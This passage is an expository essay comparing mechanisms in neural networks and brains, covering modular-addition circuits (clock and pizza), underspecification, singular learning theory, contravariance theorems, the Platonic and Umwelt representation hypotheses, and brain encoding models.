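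Researchers often compare two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activity in both. By that measure the two adders differ. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate separate hidden units in the late adder, but in the early adder they produce hidden activity of (1, 0) and (1, 1), which overlap. So two networks can compute the same function without similar representations. Networks with identical hidden activity can also compute different functions. If the late adder's output layer subtracted the second number instead of adding it, the hidden activity would not change, but the network would compute a difference.

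Braun and colleagues worked out all the solutions for networks of this type and found that many leave the hidden activity almost unconstrained. In one demonstration, a network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar if both contain the same information about a task, and proves that similar representations guarantee functional similarity in this sense. The adder and the subtractor have identical hidden activity, so they are functionally similar by this definition, and their different answers don't contradict the proof.

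Real networks are not linear, so Braun and colleagues also ran simulations with ReLU. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then found new weights that made its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images look like a picture of two elephants. The new weights did not change the label the network gave to any training image. The representations from ordinary training, however, had grouped the digits in a sensible way, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how a network would reach any particular solution.

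It is also debatable whether the early and late adders follow different procedures. The table $G$ converts every hidden state of one into a hidden state of the other, so they would count as the same under a comparison that allows linear conversion, such as Sun and Toneva's. Some of the other solutions differ more deeply because they keep information the task does not need, which no conversion can recover from a network that has dropped it. But on the whole, the result shows more about how much representations can vary than about how much procedures can.

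### What noise rules out

The freedom shrinks if a network has to go on working when its own weights are slightly wrong. The two ReLU units above show why. Both multiply a positive input by six, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 6 and 1. If the input is off by a small amount $e$, both outputs are off by $6e$, so noise in the input gives no reason to prefer either unit. Suppose instead that each weight has a small random error, independent of the other, with an average square of $s^2$. For an input of 1, the average squared error in the output is approximately

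$$(2^2 + 3^2)\,s^2 = 13s^2 \qquad \text{against} \qquad (6^2 + 1^2)\,s^2 = 37s^2.$$

The best choice is to make both weights $\sqrt{6}$, which gives $12s^2$. Balanced weights are safer, though all these units do the same thing when nothing goes wrong.

Braun and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks. Requiring a network to be robust to noise in the input, or to perform well on new data, barely constrains its representations. Requiring it to be robust to noise in the weights determines which inputs have similar representations, so the whole pattern can vary only by rotation or reflection. Their ReLU simulations agreed with this result. Rescaled networks, and networks with extra or duplicate units, lost accuracy faster than the originals as the weights became noisier.

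The rival view, that successful systems resemble each other, has some support. The strength of connections between real neurons fluctuates, so brains benefit from solutions that tolerate fluctuation. Engineers do not usually add noise to a network's weights, but they often penalise large weights, which has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressures like these may explain why brains and machines share representations. They also stress that such pressures are additional to success at the task and do not follow from it.

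### Adding numbers on a circle

A better example of different procedures would be networks trained in the ordinary way on the same data that reached the answer by different steps. The best-known candidates were trained on a small arithmetic task.

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hours start again after twelve. This is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by a fixed number $p$. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with $p = 59$. Each network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 7 comes after 6, and must select the correct one of 59 possible answers. During training, it learns a vector, or list of coordinates, for each number.

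These vectors often end up on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this arrangement. The number $a$ sits at

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes. On an ordinary clock face $k$ is 1 and each hour is 30° from the last. A circle suits the task because going past the end leads back to the start. Trained networks usually have several circles with different frequencies.

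The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier transformer, adds the two angles. The network has coordinates to work with instead of angles, so it relies on two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin(wa + wb) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For 10 + 3 with $p = 12$, the number 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°, where 1 sits.

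Zhong and colleagues described an alternative that they called the "pizza". It takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires no multiplication of one number's coordinates by the other's. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). This lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint, (−0.68, −0.18), lies on the same line through the centre, on the other side. In general,

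$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, and the area closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do both approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. In the example, the first coordinate is 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.09 for the second. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at about 27°, and the nearest hour is 1.

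Both algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a score, and the highest score wins:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza's scores shrink as $a$ and $b$ get further apart on the circle. The method fails when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other. On a clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints lie at the centre, where all the slices meet. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

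### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformer designs. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that calculates from the input how much weight to give each piece of it, and which provides a way to multiply. In the other, they kept the attention weights constant. Both designs added correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to look beyond the answers for evidence of how each one worked.

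*The Clock and the Pizza* first tested how the output responded to small changes in the vectors for the two numbers. In the pizza, the output depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so changing one should have the same effect as making an equal change to the other. In the clock, the effect of changing the vector for $a$ depends on $b$. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention, but only 33% in the network with ordinary attention.

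Next they checked whether the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between the numbers, as the pizza formula implies. On a scale where 0 means distance explains all the variation and 1 means it explains none, the network with fixed attention was at 0.17 and the other at 0.85. They also isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network and fitted both formulas to the resulting outputs. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation. The clock formula explained about 75%, which someone who had tried no other formula might have taken for a success.

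They concluded that the two designs had learned different algorithms. When they gradually changed the strength of attention across many networks, the measures switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers with perfect scores on held-out sums, only 34% passed a strict test for circular vectors. Others had arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks work for later study.

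Later work has made the contrast look weaker. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plainer networks all follow one general plan, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate common to all the groups. They also found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of $p$, as expected under this plan.

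In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one for each algorithm, and found nearly the same disc of midpoints in both. After comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The two measures from 2023 did not always distinguish the designs either. Networks with ordinary attention did differ a little from those with fixed attention, partly because a few of their units used products of the two inputs, but much less than one would expect from the names "clock" and "pizza".

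However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that if a network receives the two vectors side by side, instead of adding them or passing them through attention, its hidden activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus records both angles separately. The disc is a flattened torus, so the researchers count all these networks as one family that maps a torus to a circle.

Whether the family contains one procedure or several again depends on the level of description. All these networks place the numbers on circles and read the answer off a circle, but they combine the numbers differently. For example, pairs of numbers opposite each other on the circle all map to a single point on the disc but to different points on the torus. I think this difference matters, but it is smaller than the one Zhong and colleagues reported. The networks differ more from most people, who would add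 10 and 3 to get 13 and then subtract 12, than they do from one another.

### Perfect training scores, different behaviour

The networks discussed so far gave the same answers to sums that were not in their training data, but training does not guarantee even this. A network can get every training sum right by memorising the answers, yet fail on nearly all the others. If training continues, it may later start getting new sums right quite suddenly, which researchers call *grokking*. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The training score is perfect before and after the change, so it does not show whether the network has memorised the answers or learned a method of adding.

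Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) treat this as a general feature of machine learning in *You Are What You Eat*. They use the term *underspecification*, from a 2022 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, for cases in which the training data do not single out one solution. Many weight settings can achieve an equally low loss, but some solve the problem in different ways and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing performance cannot replace understanding what a network has learned.

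Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to classify sequences of opening and closing brackets. A model could do this by checking that the brackets nest properly, with each closing bracket matched to an earlier opening one, or by checking that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. The sequence `())(` passes the counting test but fails the nesting test. The training data contained no sequence on which the two rules give different answers, so a model could get a perfect score with either. Some models learned to check nesting and others learned to count, and they could be told apart only by testing them on new sequences.

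This is stronger evidence of different procedures than the elephants or the adders, because the two kinds of model respond differently to the same input. But it also limits the argument about people and machines, because the nesting model and the counting model have the same ability only if the stated range of tasks leaves out sequences like `())(`. In the clearest cases of different mechanisms, then, the abilities often match only over a limited range of tasks.

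### Training does not choose at random

Although several mechanisms can produce the same score, critics of the argument can point out that training is more likely to find some of them than others. If training reliably favours simple solutions, and brains do too, both might arrive at the same mechanism even though others would score equally well.

One theory makes the preference for simplicity exact. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the complexity of a solution by how precisely the weights have to be set. If many small changes to the weights do no harm, the solution is simple. The measure, written $\lambda$, is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves. Take two solutions A and B with average losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ on $n$ training examples. To a good approximation for large $n$, the odds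 in favour of A satisfy

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

If the losses are equal and B's complexity is higher by 2, then with 1,000 examples the odds favour A by $1000^2$, or a million to one. The formula can even favour a slightly wrong solution. If A's loss is worse by 0.01 but its complexity is lower by 5, A is favoured until about 4,200 examples, when B's lower loss begins to outweigh its higher complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a network might, for this reason, learn a simplified version of what its designers wanted.

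Strictly, the formula describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible weight setting based on the data. Gradient descent follows a single path through those settings, and it is still a hypothesis that it agrees with the theory. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment gives this hypothesis some support. They used the theory to calculate which training sequences would make one rule more complex relative to the other, and changed the data accordingly. After retraining, the share of models that followed each rule shifted as predicted. The result also shows that the preference can change with the data, because the data affect which rule is simpler.

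Networks trained on modular addition, like the stomach circuits of crabs, can carry out the same procedure with different implementations. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with many different learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into changes of weight. Under some rules, the networks only memorised. Under all the others, they found the same kind of solution, which represents numbers as angles on circles, and none found the pizza algorithm. With a standard rule, the network effectively used about 154 of the 256 units in its first hidden layer. When every unit received a learning signal of equal size, the network used about 254, and its accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks that spread the solution over more units coped better with the loss of units, while those that concentrated it in fewer learned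 subtraction about twice as fast.

Other details depend on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random weights at the start of training determine which frequencies a network learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each unit tends to end up with a single frequency, while the frequencies across units are spread evenly over the possible values. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes an exception, in which training a single unit does not lead to a single frequency.

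The critics are therefore right that training narrows the range of solutions, at least on this task. But brains need not narrow it in the same direction, because which solution is simplest depends on the parts available. A network that starts by adding its two input vectors learns the disc, while one that receives them side by side learns the torus, though both are trained on the same sums. A brain starts from wiring rules that fit into a genome and has to work with noisy cells that use a lot of energy. Its simplest solution could easily be complicated for a transformer, unless the task is so demanding that few solutions of any kind exist.

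## Why hard tasks might force similar mechanisms

Recognising everyday objects may be a task of this kind. People do it at a glance, from any angle and in any light, but computer scientists tried many approaches before they found one that worked. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that few mechanisms can perform a task this hard, so a network and a brain that both succeed at it probably have deep similarities. They call the general idea the contravariance principle. If it holds for most abilities that people and machines share, the argument's fourth premise, that training and evolution will probably find different mechanisms, is false.

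### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. For instance, adding `())(` to the bracket task makes it harder, because models that only count brackets then fail.

Their example compares two visual tasks. The first is to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. If the shapes are a circle and a triangle, a network could measure the area, look for corners or check a few well-chosen pixels. None of those tricks would work for the second task, which is to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, as networks do on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

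Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, since adding requirements can only shrink the set of systems that meet them all. But the remaining systems need not be more alike. A new requirement might rule out every compromise between two very different designs while allowing both designs. The tautology therefore cannot establish the substantive claim that tasks such as object recognition leave only solutions that are alike in the ways that matter for the task.

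Cao and Yamins draw an analogy to four kinds of evolutionary history. A solution is *unique* if only one path could have led to it, and *convergent* if distant lineages arrived at similar solutions, as several did with fins. It is *contingent* if very different solutions were possible but only one happened to arise, and *multiple* if very different solutions did arise. A trained network should resemble the brain in the unique and convergent cases but not in the other two. The electric fish that avoid jamming look like a convergent case, while owls and gerbils may be a multiple one.

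Biologists who find only one solution in nature cannot easily tell whether it was the only one possible or an accident. A trained network helps because it is another attempt at the same task from an independent start. Networks trained only to label images also predicted activity in monkeys' visual areas, and Cao and Yamins argue that this would be close to a miracle if the two systems had nothing important in common. Their inference is weaker if such predictions are easy to achieve in other ways, but they point out that untrained networks and shallower ones did worse.

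Cao and Yamins also give reasons why brains and networks might differ. Brains have to develop from an embryo, run on limited energy and use materials that determine how fast they work. Some features of the brain may be left over from its history and unnecessary for the task. And if evolution's solution belongs to a completely different class of mechanisms from the model's, Cao and Yamins expect the solutions to differ. So the fourth premise could still hold in many cases. The image networks they had in mind were partly modelled on the wiring of the visual cortex, but a transformer may well belong to a different class from a brain.

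### From matching layers to matching units

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. It applies two standards of similarity to the sums that units calculate before applying the nonlinear rule.

Two networks *agree linearly* at a layer if a linear formula, possibly with constants added, converts one network's sums into the other's for every input in the task. The early and late adders agree linearly, although their hidden units hold different quantities. Two networks *agree unit by unit* if each unit in one has a counterpart in the other whose sum is always the same, apart from a fixed scaling factor. In linear networks, unit-by-unit agreement is a much stricter standard, because the next layer can undo any mixing of the hidden units. With the nonlinear rule, the next layer can no longer undo arbitrary mixing, so the difference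 between the two standards is smaller.

A pair of two-unit networks shows why. Suppose the units of network A have the sums $z_1$ and $z_2$, and those of network B have the sums $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The networks agree linearly, since a linear formula gives either pair from the other, but they do not agree unit by unit. Now apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With $z_2$ fixed at 1, the units produce these outputs:

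| | $z_1 = -1$ | $z_1 = 0$ | $z_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first unit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, second unit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, first unit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, second unit: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both of B's rows, the middle number is the average of the numbers on either side. The same is true of any weighted sum of those rows, with or without a constant. But A's first unit outputs 0, 0, 1, and its middle number would have to be 0.5 to fit this pattern, so no linear formula can turn B's outputs into A's. On a graph, A's first unit bends at $z_1 = 0$ while B's units bend at −1 and 1, and taking a weighted sum cannot move a bend. If two networks do agree linearly at the next layer as well, their bends must be in the same places, so their units must match.

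The proof requires the bends to affect the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit *used* if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer responds to its output. A unit whose sum is always positive passes it on unchanged, and one whose sum is always negative outputs zero, so neither produces a bend.

This leads to a measure of how hard a task is. For layer $\ell$, $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design can bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$. If networks A and B agree linearly at layer $\ell$ and at the next layer, and A has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, then

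$$\text{share of A's units with a match in B} \ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell},$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of units in A's layer. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of them match. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still needs only 80, the guarantee falls to 8%.

This theorem assumes linear agreement at two adjacent layers, so it does not explain why networks would agree linearly in the first place. Yamins and Nayebi's other main result, which they call "zippering", addresses that question. The name comes from a pattern that earlier researchers found in image networks trained from different random weights. The networks nearly agreed linearly before the nonlinear rule, agreed less after it, and agreed more closely again at the next layer.

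The zippering theorem applies to *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units such as duplicates. If two minimal networks agree linearly at the last layer compared, they agree unit by unit at all the earlier ones. Roughly, this is because a deeper disagreement in an earlier layer would put bends in different places, and the later layers could not remove them. There are exceptions, such as when several layers cancel each other's effects, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. Training does not choose weights at random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would favour the exceptions, and they leave the question open.

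Real networks agree only approximately, so there is also an approximate version. Let $e$ be the mismatch at the last layer and $L_1, \dots, L_k$ the factors by which it can grow with each of $k$ steps back. If $\theta$ is the accuracy required for a match, with 1 meaning perfect, and the earlier layer has $d$ units, then

$$\text{share of units that match} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{e^2\, L_1^2 L_2^2 \cdots L_k^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}.$$

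Suppose $d$ is 1,000, $e$ is 0.1, $\theta$ is 0.9 and every $L$ is 2. One layer back, at least 99.6% of the units match. Five layers back, the formula gives a minimum of −2.4%, so it no longer guarantees that any units match. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the growth factors for real networks, so it is unclear how many layers the guarantee covers in practice.

They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. This conclusion applies to brains and the networks people actually train only if they meet those conditions.

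### Whether brains and large models meet the conditions

Two systems can succeed at the same task without agreeing at the last layer. The idealised clock and pizza algorithms both get modular addition right, but when two sums have the same answer, the clock gives them identical scores and the pizza usually does not. No linear formula can turn identical scores into different ones, so the zippering theorem does not apply to this pair. Yamins and Nayebi suggest, but do not prove, that performance alone eventually forces units to match. Outputs differ even more between a language model, whose last layer scores possible next pieces of text, and a brain, which ends in signals to muscles.

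Minimality is uncertain too. Large models have an enormous number of weights, but Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant comparison is between the number of units a task requires and the number in a layer. They expect this ratio, $m_\ell/d_\ell$, to be moderate or high in many real networks. Larger language models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that the added units are useful. To measure the ratio, researchers would have to narrow the layers, retrain and see when performance drops. The ratio can be low, at least on easy tasks, since some of the networks that Sager and colleagues trained on modular addition left many of their hidden units effectively unused.

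Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. But a system can save resources in different ways, which can lead to different mechanisms. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that activity can continue after the input has ended. The networks had to reproduce a number after a delay.

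The best way to keep the connection weights small is to hold the number steady in a single pattern of activity. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds this solution. A network can keep its activity lower by passing the number along a chain of patterns, holding it faintly during the delay and amplifying it just before the output is due. With $N$ units and a delay of $\tau$, the total activity cannot fall below $\tau/N$, and a chain can get down to about $\pi\tau/N$, so a chain with ten times as many units needs about a tenth of the activity. But the chain also amplifies noise along with the signal.

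Neurons use energy when they fire, so brains benefit from limiting their activity in a way that networks on chips do not. Both systems could be economical and still store the same number differently. A defender of contravariance can answer that remembering one number is easy, and the principle allows many solutions to easy tasks. Yamins and Nayebi also use "minimal" differently, to mean that no units are redundant. Even so, Qian and Pehlevan's result weakens the argument that because brains save energy, they arrive at the same solution as trained networks.

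Experiments on whether harder tasks make recurrent networks more alike have had mixed results. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar over time, even though their weights became more different. This is what contravariance predicts. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned distinct algorithms on three tasks, but varied much less on a fourth, in which the context determines which information to add up.

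But low variation among trained networks does not prove that the task caused it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains that standard training can favor simple solutions so strongly that different networks all arrive at the same one. It cites a study of context-dependent decisions in which a large population of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain data. Such networks would resemble each other because engineers trained them in the same way, and a brain with a different history could use a different solution from that range.

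The theorems also assume broadly comparable designs. Yamins and Nayebi prove them for networks that alternate linear steps with ReLU or a smooth version of it, and they allow the two networks to differ in width and depth. In transformers, units match in the nonlinear parts, but only linear agreement spreads in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to recurrent networks, whose recurrence makes them more like brains.

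If all the conditions held, matching representations would largely determine the procedure. When every unit at every layer has a counterpart, each step from one layer to the next must also match, at least for inputs that belong to the task. Agreement at a single layer is much weaker evidence, since a network that adds and one that subtracts can have identical hidden activity. Overall similarity scores can also overstate or understate the match. In Qian and Pehlevan's activity-saving networks, the patterns that made up most of the activity were not the ones that most influenced the output, so a comparison could score well and still miss the influential patterns. Yamins and Nayebi show that two networks with matching units can score low on some common measures just because one has more copies of certain units.

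### One model of reality

Contravariance is about systems that do the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder claim, that capable networks are converging on similar representations even when they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. It argues that images and text both come from the same world, so a model that learns enough from either will end up representing that world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on the wall. The shadows stand for the training data, and the objects that cast them stand for the reality that models gradually recover.

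Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak models differed more from one another.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists, so a score of 0.2 means that two out of ten match on average. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with the vision models.

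*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) explains this convergence partly through contravariance, citing Cao and Yamins. Every additional task and piece of data rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for models that do more. The paper also suggests that large models can reach a best solution that small ones cannot, while small ones reach different approximations of it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) offers theoretical support but emphasizes the variety of tasks. If the tasks together cover the structure behind the data, models can arrive at a shared representation even with limited energy or computing power.

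Huh and colleagues acknowledged an important limit: different senses pick up different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. In 2026, three groups re-examined how much convergence the evidence from Huh and colleagues showed.

### What the re-analyses left standing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large models get higher scores on many measures of representational similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When a layer has many units compared with the number of test inputs, even unrelated representations look somewhat alike. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, that means 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

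To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the near-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that most of the evidence for global convergence had come from model size, but that models do increasingly agree about which items are close to each other. They named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

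*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison had changed two things at once, because the near-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It joined each model's 1,024 items into one connected network with the smallest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. This score also rose with ability after the correction. Across the 204 pairs, its correlation with the near-neighbour score was 0.968. Some correlation is expected, because such a network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour.

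You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. Under their mildest rule, a shared link whose length differed by 10% between the models counted for 0.91 of a link, and the local and global scores both kept more than 80% of their original levels. Under a stricter rule, the same link counted for 0.39, and the scores fell to 39% and 35% of those levels. When a 10% difference made a link count for almost nothing, less than 6% remained. Some of this drop is built into the rules, but the scores' rise with model ability also flattened out at both scales. The researchers found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. On this evidence, the models roughly agree on what is related to what, but not on how closely.

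*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near, and two models can pick the same ones because there are no closer matches. In a larger collection, a vision model given a picture of a car might find cars in the same pose, while a language model given the caption might find cars of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both worked with images, or both with text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The agreement between vision and language remained when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always holding the nearest 1% of items.

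This problem also applies to the results of You and colleagues for images and text, which came from the same 1,024 pairs. Longer captions made the language and vision models more similar, but only up to 100–250 words. Recent language models also did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. Their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose, while their similarity to vision models levelled off.

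The remaining agreement is about broad categories. Vision and language models both put cars near other cars, but arrange the cars differently. Finding this agreement between models that never received the same kind of data is a real discovery, but it is weak evidence against the fourth premise, since two systems can sort the world into similar categories by very different procedures.

### Similar lives, similar representations

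The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but they do not see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which they take to include its senses, surroundings, goals, body and energy supply. A network also has an Umwelt, set by its design, training data and objective. On this view, two systems should have similar representations to the extent that these conditions overlap.

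The main disagreement with the Platonic view is over how to interpret differences between representations. If there is one best representation of reality, a capable system that departs from it has made an error or has not finished learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. Sharp vision helps some hunters, but it takes energy and time, and an animal that has to dodge fast-approaching objects may be better off without it. A network trained to recognise dog breeds picks out different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world. Bosch and colleagues also doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would represent things as a person does.

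They also explain the similarities by the training data. Most of the networks in these studies learned from photos people took of places where people live, labeled with categories people named. If researchers sample only systems with a human-like Umwelt, or perceived world, they will find convergence whether or not all systems converge.

van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, considers a similar worry, that networks resemble each other because they echo the statistics of the same datasets. He points out that this cannot be the whole story if the features that networks share are also those that best match the brain, since no brain learned from ImageNet. Perhaps both have run into limits that any efficient solution to the task must respect. Bosch and colleagues could answer that ImageNet and human experience overlap a great deal, so the brain match does not show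 whether the task or the shared surroundings are responsible.

Their hypothesis has its own weakness. It involves so many conditions that someone can nearly always explain a similarity by an overlap in some of them and a difference by a mismatch in others. It becomes testable only if researchers state in advance which conditions matter and how much. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles, because every animal that moves has to deal with them.

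### Observations that would separate the views

| | Contravariance | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of similarity | The demands of a hard task that both systems perform | The reality behind all data | Overlap in senses, data, goals and resources |
| When similarity should increase | As the shared task gets harder | As models become more capable, whatever their data | As the conditions of learning become more alike |
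| Differences between capable systems | Details that do not matter for the task | Errors, which shrink with more learning | Often useful, and repeated in systems with similar conditions |

To test the Platonic hypothesis against the Umwelt hypothesis, researchers need capable systems trained under conditions that overlap very little. For example, they could train one group of networks to name objects in ordinary photographs and another to find nectar in ultraviolet images of the same meadows, then repeat the training with larger networks. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, similarity between the groups should keep rising towards the level within each group. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, it should stop well short of that level, and the same differences should reappear whenever training restarts from new random weights. Koepke and colleagues' results look more like the second pattern,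 but they tested the trend by comparing newer language models with a fixed set of vision models, so their test doesn't show what would happen if both kinds improved together.

Neither outcome would decide the fourth premise, which is about systems that share a task but differ in materials and history. A better test would give two groups of networks the same task and data but penalise one group for large weights and the other for activity, as in Qian and Pehlevan's study, while making the task steadily harder. Researchers would then intervene on the networks' internal states to see whether they respond alike. If the two groups converged on the same mechanism as the task got harder, contravariance would have passed a severe test. If they still used different mechanisms on tasks as hard as recognising objects or holding a conversation, that would give the fourth premise a kind of support it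 currently lacks.

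## What brain recordings show about shared mechanisms

Researchers can record activity inside a brain and a network while both receive the same pictures or the same story. Comparing these recordings should give better evidence about mechanisms than comparing answers. But a recording covers a few hundred places in the brain, the network has thousands of units, and nobody knows which places correspond to which units. Most studies therefore use an *encoding model*, a fitted map, usually linear, that predicts the brain's activity from the network's.

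### How an encoding model works

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) follow a typical procedure in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They start with recordings from monkeys that looked at 2,560 images while electrodes measured activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. They give the same images to a network and record the activity of the units in one layer. Then, using 90% of the images, they find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches the recordings at each site, with a separate set of weights for each one.

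Suppose the layer has only two units. One image produces the activity (1, 0) in the network and a reading of 2 at the electrode, and another produces (0, 1) and a reading of 1. The fitted weights are then 2 and 1, which predict a reading of 3 for a new image with the activity (1, 1).

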